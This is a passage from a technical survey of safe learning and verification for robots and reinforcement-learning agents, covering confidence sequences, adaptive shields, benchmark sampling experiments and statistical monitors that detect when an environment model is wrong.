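
In their experiments with learning agents, Schnitzer and colleagues solved the model again whenever the count for any state-action pair had doubled. This method responds faster to data about rarely visited states but requires more runs, which can reach about 1,400 with 100 state-action pairs and a million steps. They used smaller models in these experiments because each model had to be solved repeatedly.

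With a confidence sequence, the operators can also run the verifier whenever they expect the verdict to change, without using up any of α.

Each run can also start from the result of the last one. Ordinary value iteration starts at 0 and approaches the risk from below, so stopping it early understates the risk. But if the last run ended with upper bounds that another sweep would not raise, a sweep over the smaller set can't raise them either, because it maximises over fewer distributions. Each sweep then lowers the bounds or leaves them unchanged, and they never fall below the worst-case risk, so the verifier can stop after any sweep and still have a valid bound. In models where the robot can go round in a safe loop, the bounds may get stuck above the exact value, which makes the shield stricter but not unsafe.

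Waiting to repeat the proof is harmless only if the environment stays the same. If someone waxes the corridor floor after the last proof, the new θ may lie outside the old plausible set, in which case the old proof no longer applies. Running the verifier more often on the same set wouldn't help. But the robot can update the plausible set after every crossing even if it rarely repeats the proof, because each update changes the record for only one state and action. If the set becomes empty, the robot can switch to the detour without waiting for the next verifier run.

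## Sampling experiments on benchmark models

Data from a real robot are usually harder to get than computing time, because someone has to supervise each trial and pick the robot up when it falls. Researchers can use a simulator to measure how much data a method needs. They let an algorithm sample the simulated system, with resets to the start allowed at any time, until it has estimated a given probability accurately enough, and then count the samples.

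### Twenty methods on the same models

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods in this way on standard benchmark models, including network protocols and a small Pac-Man game. The models have between 62 and 345,120 states, and most have fewer than 15,000. Each method had to find the highest achievable probability of reaching certain target states, to within a given precision and with 90% or 99% confidence. There were 320 combinations of model and method. Each run was limited to 120 seconds, and the sample counts are averages over ten runs.

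A method's score is the geometric mean, over the models, of its sample count divided by the best method's. The value-based test, which makes a single bet against the whole distribution over next states, scored 1.3. The method of Ashok and colleagues, the only earlier one that splits α correctly, scored 50, so the value-based test needed about 38 times fewer samples on geometric average. The value-based test ran out of time on one model, which counts as twice the sample count of the worst method. Without that model, its score is 1.1.

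Better statistics account for only part of this gain. Earlier tools work in rounds and split α first among the rounds, then among the state-action pairs. Kueffner and colleagues reverse this order, so their tool can update its estimates after every sample and use them to choose the next action. The table gives the scores of both designs with the same types of interval.

| Interval | Shares of α | In rounds | After every sample |
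|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | halving | 19 | 1.6 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 6/(π²i²) | 5.9 | about 2 |
| Hoeffding | halving | 22 | 2.7 |
| Hoeffding | 6/(π²i²) | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Bernstein | halving | 23 | 4.1 |
| Bernstein | 6/(π²i²) | 8.6 | 5.0 |

Updating after every sample reduced the score by a factor of 1.7 to 12, while replacing the best of these intervals with the value-based test only lowered it from 1.6 to 1.3. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that continuous updates help because they steer the sampling towards the parts of the model that matter. The exact factors depend on the penalty for timeouts, because several of the older designs timed out. Betting doesn't always help. The betting sequence based on Hoeffding's bound scored 11, much worse than ordinary Hoeffding intervals with a union bound.

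The value-based test is most useful when an action has many possible results. In a model called evade, which averages 2.9 next states per action, it needed about 320,000 samples, while the uniform mixture applied to one transition at a time needed 1.35 million. In a model of the FireWire protocol, which averages only 1.06 next states per action, the uniform mixture needed slightly fewer samples (123,000 against 139,000).

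The target precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.9, which is coarse for safety purposes. An estimate accurate only to within 0.05 is often not enough to tell whether a risk is below a limit of 0.05. For a probability near one half, improving the precision from 0.05 to 0.005 takes about a hundred times as many samples. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing a method than for estimating how many trials a safety case would need.

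### The price of staying valid

Kueffner and colleagues also tested the methods on single actions to see how much precision they lose by staying valid at all times. They generated random distributions over 2, 5, 10 or 50 next states, assigned random values to those states and drew 100,000 samples from each distribution. They measured the gap between the lowest and highest expected values that each method left possible at 90% confidence. For comparison, they used Clopper–Pearson intervals that use all of α at one sample size.

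The value-based test was always among the best methods, and was sometimes more precise than intervals that are valid at only one time. Kueffner and colleagues conclude that requiring validity at all times reduces precision surprisingly little.

This probably understates the disadvantage of the confidence sequence, because the Clopper–Pearson intervals also lose precision by splitting α among the next states. Suppose an action has 50 equally likely next states, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 100,000 samples, a uniform-mixture test of the whole distribution determines the expected value to within about 0.018, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals determine it to within about 0.017. But a fixed-sample test of the whole distribution, which doesn't split α, determines it to within 0.007. For two equally likely next states with values 0 and 1, the uniform mixture determines the expected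 value to within 0.0063, and an ordinary 90% interval determines it to within 0.0026.

In both cases, requiring the interval to be valid at all times makes it about two and a half times as wide, so someone who looked only once could reach the same precision with about a sixth of the data. A mixture tuned in advance to the expected amount of data would reduce the extra width.

### Known graphs and free resets

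The algorithms in these experiments know from the start which next states each action can lead to. Kueffner and colleagues point out that without this knowledge, or at least a lower limit on the probability of every transition that exists, no finite amount of data can rule out an unseen transition with a tiny probability. One such transition can change the probability of eventually reaching a state from 0 to 1.

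If the engineers know such a limit, the algorithm can spend part of α on learning the graph. It keeps sampling an action until its lower bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes it has seen add up to at least 1 minus the limit, which leaves no room for another outcome. This can take a lot of data. Suppose every possible outcome of crossing the corridor has a probability of at least 0.001, and the robot never slips. With half of α = 0.05, the uniform mixture needs about 13,000 clean crossings to establish that reaching the far end is the only possible outcome. With all of α, it needs only 158 to establish that θ is below 0.05.

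The algorithms also choose the actions that currently seem most likely to reach the target states, so if the targets are the unsafe states, they search for the most dangerous behaviour. This is efficient in a simulator, where a reset repairs all damage, but a real robot that chose actions this way would slip even more often than one that simply crossed the corridor.

### How much data shared parameters save

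The methods above treat every state and action as a separate unknown, unlike the parametric sets of Schnitzer and colleagues, in which states and actions can share unknowns. After 100,000 simulated runs of their largest rover model, the pooled intervals place the probability of success between 0 and 0.88. Combining the intervals through the shared unknowns narrows this range to between 0.60 and 0.64, a gain similar to that in the smaller rover model.

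The gain is smaller in the model of a company trying to win customers. With 1,000 levels of customer engagement, the pooled intervals for the expected cost run from 39.1 to 45.4, and the combined ones from 41.3 to 43.8. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so pooling would need about six times as many runs to produce intervals as narrow.

In a second set of experiments, the algorithm chose its own data by following the policy that looked best under the most favourable plausible model, and it repeatedly updated the set of models. Schnitzer and colleagues recorded the guaranteed and true values of the policy with the best worst-case guarantee so far. With the tightest version of the combined set, the algorithm reached a given guarantee with up to ten times fewer runs than with pooled intervals. The version that bounds each expression needs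 less computation and did almost as well. The benchmark models had only 99 to 5,139 states.

The theorem behind the guarantees assumes a fixed set of independent samples, but in these runs earlier results influenced how often the algorithm tried each action. Correcting for this would probably not change the comparison much. The aircraft model has 271 different expressions and an overall error level of 0.001, so each interval already has an error level of about 4 in a million. If the algorithm updated each interval only at preset sample sizes and divided its error level among a thousand of them, the intervals would be about 27% wider, and reaching the same width would take about 60% more data. Both types of set would need this correction, so most of the tenfold difference should remain.

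Schnitzer and colleagues also tried replacing the polytope of plausible parameters with an ellipsoid. The inequality behind the ellipsoid holds at all sample sizes at once without modification, so it suits the loop. They found the polytope tighter overall, and for the customer model the ellipsoid's range of 38.5 to 47.7 was even wider than the pooled intervals' range. But for the largest aircraft model, when they bounded each expression separately, the ellipsoid gave a success probability between 0.768 and 0.844, slightly tighter than the polytope's 0.754 to 0.850.

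### Intervals that can move

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier loop of this kind. It samples runs from an MDP with a known graph, updates an interval for each transition probability and computes the policy with the best worst-case performance. "Anytime" means that the user can stop at any moment and get a policy, not that the intervals are anytime-valid.

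The main method comes from Bayesian statistics. Each interval has a strength, a range for the number of earlier samples it supposedly represents. The new bounds are weighted averages of the old bounds and the observed frequency. The upper end of the strength range determines the weight of the old bounds if the frequency agrees with the old interval, and the lower end determines it if they conflict, so conflicting data count for more.

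Suppose the interval for a slip is 0.01 to 0.03, with a strength of 100 to 200. If the robot slips twice in the next 100 crossings, the interval becomes 0.013 to 0.027. If someone has waxed the floor and the robot slips ten times instead, the interval becomes 0.055 to 0.065, and a robot with a limit of 0.05 switches to the detour. A running intersection can't move outside its earlier bounds like this.

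Suilen and colleagues report that the method works well on several benchmarks. They compare it with worst-case policies based on intervals from UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the method's intervals have no coverage guarantee. In the example, the new slip rate may well be 0.10, which is outside the updated interval. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the width of the intervals falls in proportion to 1/n, while the typical error of an observed frequency falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

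For a fair coin, with a starting interval of almost 0 to 1 and a strength of 10, the interval is only 0.001 wide after 10,000 tosses, but the observed frequency of heads is typically off by 0.005. The interval has only about an 8% chance of containing the true value, and this chance approaches zero as the tosses continue. Even in the small example that Suilen and colleagues use to illustrate their method, one intermediate interval is 0.2 to 0.4 for a transition whose true probability is 0.1.

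The paper also offers Hoeffding intervals and does prove their coverage, but only for a single data set. It is one of the six papers that Kueffner and colleagues criticise for reusing the whole error level at every update. The experiments can therefore show that the loop finds good policies, but not that the policies are safe with a stated probability.

### Runs that differ from one another

A confidence sequence for a transition probability normally assumes that the probability stays the same from one run to the next. *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski, 2025) allows it to vary within a bounded range. In the corridor, for example, the slip probability might depend on how recently someone mopped the floor.

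Mazumdar and colleagues build a set of distributions around the observed frequencies, using the Wasserstein distance. This distance generally measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. They treat all states as equally far apart, so only the amount matters. The set has to be large enough to allow for the variation between runs and the sampling error. More data reduce the sampling error but not the variation between runs.

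Suppose the slip probability always stays within some range of width 0.01, but the engineers don't know where that range lies. With enough data, they can learn the average slip probability over past runs, but the probability on the next run may still be up to 0.01 higher. With a limit of 0.05, the robot may therefore cross only if the average is at most 0.04, no matter how many runs the engineers have recorded. They also have to supply the width of 0.01 themselves.

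Mazumdar and colleagues derive their bound for one fixed policy from a finite number of recorded runs and illustrate it with a numerical example instead of benchmarks. To use their set in the loop, engineers would need an allowance for sampling error that holds at all sample sizes at once.

The set can also become very pessimistic for long tasks. Because all states are equally far apart, it includes models that move probability directly from any state to an unsafe one, even if no such transition exists. If these models can move 0.01 at every step, a 50-step task has a worst-case risk of at least 1 − 0.99^50, or about 0.39, even if the risk estimated from the observed frequencies is zero. Engineers who know the transition graph can avoid this by excluding models with impossible transitions.

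## Simulations of agents that act while they learn

Unlike the algorithms in the sampling experiments, a robot that learns while it works can't undo a crash with a reset. Its safety rules also limit what it can learn, since it gets no data about actions that its shield blocks.

### A shield recomputed during training

Brorholt and colleagues let an agent learn by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, while a shield restricts its actions. The agent is given the possible next states for each action, but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, the program estimates these probabilities from all the data so far and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk of a violation over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. If no action meets this limit, the shield allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available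 risk.

The five environments have between 202 and 2,000 states. In the aircraft environment, the agent must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. In antlion, an ant must get past a predator, and the closer the ant gets, the more often it slips towards the predator. Sinkholes has several goals and holes, and crossroads offers a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In gravity, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and can end the episode early at an exit.

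The program estimates the probabilities in one of three ways. The first is a point estimate, which gives a single model. The second uses Hoeffding intervals with an error level of 0.1. The third, the default, uses the movable intervals of Suilen and colleagues, which have no coverage guarantee. With either kind of interval, the shield can use the worst case (pessimistic) or the best case (optimistic).

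In most environments, over 100 repetitions, the default pessimistic shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The loss in reward varied widely. In gravity, an agent without a shield ended up with a reward of 30.35, and 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe, even though violations carried a penalty. The shield with the true probabilities reduced these figures to 19.86 and 4.5%, and the default shield reduced them to 8.27 and 3.9%. With pessimistic Hoeffding intervals, the final policy was never unsafe, but its reward was −2.56. Each step in gravity slightly reduces the reward, so the agent had presumably learned to leave without visiting much.

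In the aircraft environment, the default shield's final policy was unsafe 8.3% of the time, above the 5% limit. The shield could rarely certify any action, so it mostly fell back on the least bad ones. This fallback has no guarantee, unlike the detour in the corridor. Pessimism also kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found, because that route had the most data and so looked safest.

In antlion, the point estimate kept the agent close to its starting position, even though it might seem the least cautious choice. Smoothing probably explains this. The estimator starts with nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome, so an untried action looks dangerous. In the corridor, this estimator would need 162 clean crossings to bring its estimate of θ down to 0.05, slightly more than the 158 that the uniform mixture needs for a guarantee.

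The table gives the final policy's reward and its probability of an unsafe episode for three intervals between updates, with the default shield.

| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes | Every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
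| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

Verifying more often made the agent much worse off in antlion and gravity, whereas in the loop described earlier it can only bring extra freedom sooner. A likely explanation is that the first shield is computed without data, so nearly all actions look equally dangerous and the shield allows nearly all of them. The agent then explores almost freely until the first update, and an early update confines it to whatever it has tried by then. In sinkholes, verifying more often increased reward, and Brorholt and colleagues found no schedule that was best everywhere.

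The length of the shield's lookahead also affects safety. In crossroads, shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same rate as with no shield. No episodes were unsafe when the lookahead was 100 steps or more.

### What remains of the guarantee

Only the Hoeffding intervals in this study have a finite-sample guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues divide the error level of 0.1 among all the unknown transition probabilities but not among the updates, so each new shield uses the full 0.1 again on the accumulated data. In a run of 10,000 episodes with updates every 1,000, the program computes nine shields from data. The union bound then guarantees only that the probability of at least one set of intervals being wrong is at most 0.9.

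The real probability is surely much lower, because the nine data sets overlap and Hoeffding's bound is conservative. Dividing the 0.1 among the updates would make the intervals only about 9% wider in a model with 5,000 unknown probabilities. But this wouldn't quite restore the guarantee, because earlier results affect how often the agent tries each action, as they do in the experiments of Schnitzer and colleagues. A confidence sequence for each state and action solves both problems.

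*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes another way to update a shield during learning. The agent collects one batch of data to propose a larger shield and a separate batch to certify it, and uses only the certified version. Chance patterns in the certifying data therefore can't influence the proposal. Over many updates, each certificate still needs its own share of the error level.

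Brorholt and colleagues deliberately leave a larger gap in the guarantee. On 5% of steps, or about five times in a 100-step episode, their agent picks an action at random from *all* actions, including those the shield blocks. When they restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, so it missed better routes in antlion and gravity. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how adaptive shields behave, but they don't test a safety guarantee.

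### Ten arms that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested their harm bounds on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list specifies which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Pulling an arm whose average equals the threshold causes one half the time.

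Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory with the same prior weight. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a risk limit. An episode ends if the guardrail blocks all ten arms, and otherwise lasts up to 25 steps. Bengio and colleagues averaged the deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes.

One guardrail uses the true theory. It allowed almost no deaths with a low risk limit, but deaths were common with a limit of 0.1 because the limit applies to each pull separately. A second guardrail averages the explosion probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. It prevented all deaths at low limits, but at higher limits the agent died often and generally earned less than with the first guardrail.

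The third guardrail takes the worst case over the ranked set of theories described earlier, and its behaviour depends heavily on the cutoff c for keeping a theory. With c close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. With c close to 0, it blocked almost every arm, even at the higher risk limits, so there were few deaths and little reward. With intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. A fourth guardrail, based on the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, was about as cautious as the third with a low cutoff.

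The theorem covers only the most cautious cutoffs in this range. The true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires a cutoff below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing for cutoffs above 0.001. The agent earned a reasonable reward with middling cutoffs, which were almost certainly above 0.001.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the worst case over the kept theories was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger cutoffs, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large cutoff usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, so we can learn little from it about the decisions that matter most.

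They list excessive caution as an open problem because a theory can fit all the data so far and still predict, for example, a fall on crossing 1,000.

### Agents that manage their own error budget

Feng and colleagues report more encouraging results. They tested the shields with symbolic bounds in four simulated case studies. Each compares an agent without a shield, one whose shield keeps its initial bounds, which represents fixed-set verification, and one whose shield uses improving bounds, which represents the shrinking set. All three agents receive the same estimates of the unknown quantities as inputs, so any difference comes from the shield.

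In the first study, a train carries goods up and down the same hill. In the second, the train faces a new track in every episode and has to stop at a station. In the third, a robot with a lamp has to cross a river at night over a bridge whose position it doesn't know. In the fourth, an aircraft meets an intruder that may or may not follow the standard rules for avoiding collisions. The table gives the average return after training and the number of crashes during training, averaged over three runs.

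| Case study | Return without shield | Return with improving bounds | Return with fixed bounds | Crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| River | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded agent ever crashed. The fixed bounds lowered the agent's return. The improving bounds recovered about half of that loss on the single hill, 79% and 89% on the varied tracks, 95% with the intruder, and all of it at the river.

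In all the studies except the single hill, each episode has an error budget of one in ten million. The simulations include too few episodes to confirm a rate that low. The varied-track runs contain at least 12,000 episodes between them, and the absence of crashes shows only that the crash rate is probably below about 1 in 4,000. The one-in-ten-million figure rests on the proofs, whose assumptions the simulators satisfy by design. For example, the train's shield knows the exact size of the measurement noise and the maximum rate at which the slope can change.

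The agents also learned how to use the budget. On irregular tracks with a precise sensor, combining a few recent measurements works best, because older ones come from places with a different slope. On regular tracks with a noisy sensor, larger batches work better. Feng and colleagues compared the learned strategy with fixed rules that combine all available measurements at regular intervals. The best fixed rule differed between the two kinds of track, and the learned strategy did at least as well as the best rule on each.

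In the river task, the agent learned to search for the bridge without being programmed to do so. It walked towards the water, switched on its lamp, followed the bank until it saw the bridge, and then crossed. Its shield blocked it from crossing until it had located the bridge, so the reward for crossing also rewarded finding the bridge. The agent with fixed bounds never learned the task. The search works because the bridge is visible from the bank, so the agent can collect the data it needs without first doing anything dangerous.

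### Why caution can prevent learning

The delivery robot can learn about the wet floor only by crossing it, and no learning algorithm can get round this. Suppose the plausible set still contains θ = 1, and the operators want the probability of a slip over the whole run to be at most 0.10 under every model in the set. If θ is 1, the first crossing ends in a slip, so the probability that the robot ever attempts a crossing must be at most 0.10. Nothing the robot observes before its first crossing depends on θ, so this probability is the same whatever θ is. Even if the corridor is perfectly safe, there is at least a 90% chance that the robot never crosses and never learns anything about the floor.

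The robot therefore needs information from somewhere else, or the operators have to accept more risk.

Supervised trials require labour, but the guarantee still holds as long as the floor is the same with and without the technicians. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest giving their agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

A simulator or old records can take the place of the trials. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes such data is available from the start. The program samples transitions, then builds a set of models and a shield before it lets the agent learn. In the experiments, the agents stayed safe and earned more reward as the number of samples grew, while agents using an existing type of shield built on point estimates could violate the limit. But a simulator may differ from reality. If θ is 0.01 in the simulator and the engineers can show that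 the real value differs by at most 0.03, then the real θ is at most 0.04 and the robot may cross. If they can only show that the difference is at most 0.05, the real θ could be as high as 0.06 and the robot may not cross. More simulated crossings won't help, because they don't show how far the simulator is from reality.

A safe fallback allows some exploration when danger builds up gradually. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a cautious policy that is already safe under every model in the initial set. The agent may try something new as long as it could still switch to this policy in time. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to the worst-case future cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. The total must stay within a budget. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent may take an action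 with a worst-case future cost of 5, but not one with 7. (The actual calculation gives later costs less weight.) After each episode, the program narrows its set of plausible models by intersecting the new set with the earlier ones, so the agent can explore further in the next episode.

Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the *expected* cost of every episode stays within the limit. This requires the environment to change smoothly from state to state, with known bounds on how fast, so that data from one state are informative about its neighbours. A robot could use this in a corridor that gets gradually wetter by testing the edge and backing off. The method would not help if the first step onto the floor determined the outcome, because the robot would have no chance to back off.

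Optimistic exploration needs no outside data, but it gives up safety while the agent learns. Suppose the robot keeps crossing until the data show that θ is above 0.05. If θ is really 0.08, even the best test at α = 0.05 takes about 370 crossings on average, during which the robot slips about 30 times. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, which does not prevent these early slips.

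If the limit of 0.05 applies to each trip separately, a robot can explore within it by crossing on a random 5% of trips, even if θ is 1. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* could permit this, because it restricts the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions instead of banning actions. The robot would need about 3,160 trips to collect 158 crossings. If θ is 0.08, those crossings would still include about 13 slips, the same number as if the robot crossed on every trip, but spread over more trips.

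### Physical robots and neural world models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete loop, with anytime-valid confidence sequences and repeated verification, either on a physical robot or with a neural network as the world model. Parts of the design have been tested, however.

The most direct physical test of confidence sequences concerns trust between robots. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) had five honest robots agree on a common direction while three malicious ones sent false headings. Each malicious robot also posed as two others, so nine of the 14 apparent team members were malicious. The honest robots measured the directions of incoming radio signals, because several "robots" whose signals come from the same place probably share one transmitter. These measurements gave each communication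 link a stream of trust scores between 0 and 1. A robot accepted messages over a link only once the lower end of a confidence sequence for the link's average score was above one half.

Kaminsky and colleagues replayed the trust scores from 35 trials through this method and through an earlier one that trusts links at first. The earlier method accepted 70.3 malicious messages per trial on average, and in every trial the team's final heading fell outside the range of the honest robots' initial headings. The new method accepted none, but it was slower to trust links, which delayed cooperation. Each link needed about 21 measurements before trusted links connected all the honest robots, compared with fewer than two for the earlier method.

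The guarantee is weaker for the team than for each link. Each trial has 45 links from malicious to honest robots, each with an error level of 0.05. These add up to more than 1, so the combined bound on the chance of any error guarantees nothing. The scores separated the two groups so clearly that no error occurred. Dividing 0.05 among the 45 links would probably raise the number of measurements needed to classify every link correctly from about 40 to about 65.

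The robots can keep learning despite distrust, because they still receive radio signals from robots whose messages they ignore. This makes the problem easier than the corridor problem. The method also tests communication links rather than models of how the environment responds to actions.

In a second experiment, three robots with cameras built a shared map in the form of a neural network, while an attacker tried to add a false obstacle and hide a real hazard. With the confidence sequences, the map stayed within a few centimetres of the one built without an attack. But a computer generated the trust scores for this experiment, and the networks learned from recorded data after the robots had finished driving.

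Wendl and colleagues come closest to the complete loop. They tested their method on real hardware and standard simulated tasks, and report that it outperformed earlier methods and that the results support the theory. Their proof assumes that the set of plausible models contains the true one with high probability, while in the experiments neural networks supply both the model and the estimate of its uncertainty. Engineers can recalibrate such estimates against data, but this doesn't prove that they are right in states the robot has never visited. Because searching the set for the worst model would take too much computation, the program instead adds a penalty to the objective wherever the model is uncertain. The theorem shows that a large enough penalty covers the worst case.

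Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, verify safety using a neural network trained to predict how the environment behaves. They measure the network's prediction errors on data not used to train it, and use those errors to set a margin. With 99 errors and an error level of 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest, and a new error of the same kind stays within it with probability at least 0.95. This technique, conformal prediction, requires no assumptions about the network. To cover a whole run, they treat its largest weighted error as a single measurement. A verifier then computes every state the system could reach if each prediction were off by up to the margin, and checks that they are all safe.

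They tested this on seven control tasks, including balancing a pole, keeping a car in its lane and flying a drone, and reported high rewards and stronger provable guarantees than earlier methods. But the margin may not hold for new runs that differ from the ones used to measure the errors. When an agent changes its policy, it visits different states, where the network may be less accurate, so the engineers have to measure the errors again with new data.

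## Experiments on alarms that guard a single-model proof

A single-model proof lets the robot work from the first day, so it may be better than shrinking-set verification if its alarm is fast enough. Researchers have tested monitors, the programs that raise these alarms, on hundreds of combinations of models and environments.

### A fair bet against a set of models

In Kurečka and colleagues' example, an agent on a line of cells chooses at each step to go left or right. In the model, it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. To allow for errors in the model, the engineers widen 0.75 to an interval from 0.65 to 0.85. In the real environment, a steady wind raises the probability of moving right by 0.2, so a choice of right succeeds with probability 0.95 and a choice of left with probability 0.55, both outside the interval.

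The monitor bets against the model as described earlier. When the agent chooses right, one possible bet pays 1.1 if the agent moves right and 0.4 if it slips. A bet is fair against the whole set if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every model in the set. The highest expected payoff here is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. If the alarm sounds when the monitor's wealth reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% by Ville's inequality.

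In the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.95 log 1.1 + 0.05 log 0.4, or about 0.045, per step. If the agent always chooses right, the alarm goes off after about log 20 / 0.045 ≈ 67 steps.

The fastest-growing bet divides the true probabilities by those of the closest model in the set. At each step it multiplies the monitor's wealth by 0.95/0.85 = 1.118 or 0.05/0.15 = 0.333, and it needs about 59 steps to raise the alarm. A real monitor doesn't know the true probabilities, so it uses an estimate from earlier steps instead. If the estimate is inside the set, the closest model is the estimate itself. The bet then multiplies wealth by 1 whatever happens, so the monitor loses nothing while it has no evidence against the set. An older method starts from any stakes and scales them down until the bet is fair, but it can slowly lose wealth in the same situation.

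### Why betting is enough

A monitor could also use averages, run lengths or any other statistic. Kurečka and colleagues prove that these give no advantage over betting if the set of possible next-state distributions is a polytope after every history, as it is for intervals. In that case, for every valid monitor, some betting monitor with the same α raises its alarm at least as early on every history possible under the set.

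The theorem allows the environment to switch to a different distribution in the set at every step. A worst-case proof over a rectangular set allows this too, so the monitor and the verifier can cover the same environments.

Without this freedom to switch, the result can fail. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the corridor's slip rate is constant but could be anything from 0 to 1. A slip is certain at rate 1 and a clean crossing is certain at rate 0, so a bet that is fair under every rate can never pay more than 1, and the monitor's wealth can never grow. This holds even if slips and clean crossings alternate perfectly for a hundred crossings, which makes every constant rate implausible. The monitor would detect this pattern by betting against each rate separately, as in the construction of the plausible set.

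### Why a learned model is eventually rejected

The number of observations a monitor needs depends on D, the growth rate from the corridor calculations. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that any valid test that is sure to eventually reject a false hypothesis needs at least log(1/α)/D independent observations on average to do so. If the hypothesis is a set of models, D is the smallest value for any model in the set.

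Suppose the engineers estimate a slip rate from n trial crossings. If the estimate is off by one standard error, D is about 1/(2n). At α = 0.05, rejecting the model then takes at least about 6n further crossings on average. For a model learned from 600 trials, even the best possible alarm would need about 3,600 crossings on average to reject it.

Larger models can fail sooner relative to the amount of data used to build them. If engineers build a model with 100 unknown probabilities, each estimated from 600 observations, they use 60,000 observations, but an ideal alarm would still need only about 3,600 *in total* to go off. A real monitor takes longer because it has to discover the errors first. An alarm for a set of models is more informative than an alarm for a single learned model because it indicates an error larger than the engineers allowed for.

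### What the monitor looks at

Earlier monitors differ mainly in how they summarise the data. In *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains*, Fields, Javidi and Shekhar (2025) test a single known Markov chain, which is an MDP with a fixed policy. Their monitor estimates the next-state probabilities separately for each state and bets on those estimates. They prove that as α approaches zero, its average detection time approaches that of a test that knows the true chain in advance.

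Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, extend this to a set of chains, provided that the true chain keeps returning to every state. Their test compares the observed frequencies with the closest chain in the set, and it too is optimal as α approaches zero. At ordinary values of α, its threshold can be very high. With 100 states visited 100 times each, the logarithm of the evidence must reach about 16,800, compared with log 20, or about 3, for a betting monitor. This probably explains why the test never raised an alarm when Kurečka and colleagues tried it on their grid environments.

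*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) instead scores how well the model predicts each step. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. The monitor gives a confidence sequence for the average score. This score doesn't directly test whether the model is true, because even a true model predicts badly when the environment is very random.

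The monitor can, however, compare two models on the same data. On eight benchmark chains, Henzinger and colleagues severely distorted the true model by making its likely transitions unlikely and vice versa. The monitor identified the true model as the better one after 29 to 52 steps on average. With milder random errors, it needed 71 to 105 steps on five of the chains and reached no decision within 1,000 steps on the other three. Henzinger and colleagues also give more weight to transitions that matter for safety, such as an exit from a group of states that is permanently safe according to the model. In a small example, the weighted monitor detected such an error sooner than the unweighted one.

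Scores can fail to reveal an error. If a model gives heads a probability of one half, its Brier score is 0.5 on every toss, however biased the coin is. Similarly, on the windy line, the model without its margins gives every slip a probability of 0.25, but the true probability is 0.05 when the agent chooses right and 0.45 when it chooses left. If the agent chooses each direction half the time, slips occur in 25% of steps, as predicted, so a monitor that uses only the predicted probability of each outcome can't detect the wind.

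If the agent chooses left 90% of the time, slips occur in 41% of steps and a mismatch is visible in the scores. Kurečka and colleagues measured how long different monitors took to detect this mismatch on a line of 13 cells with α = 0.05.

| Information used for the bets | Average steps before the alarm |
|---|---|
| True probabilities (ideal monitor) | 130 |
| Predicted probability and position | 350 |
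| Prediction score | 1,200 |
| Separate estimate for every transition | 2,100 |

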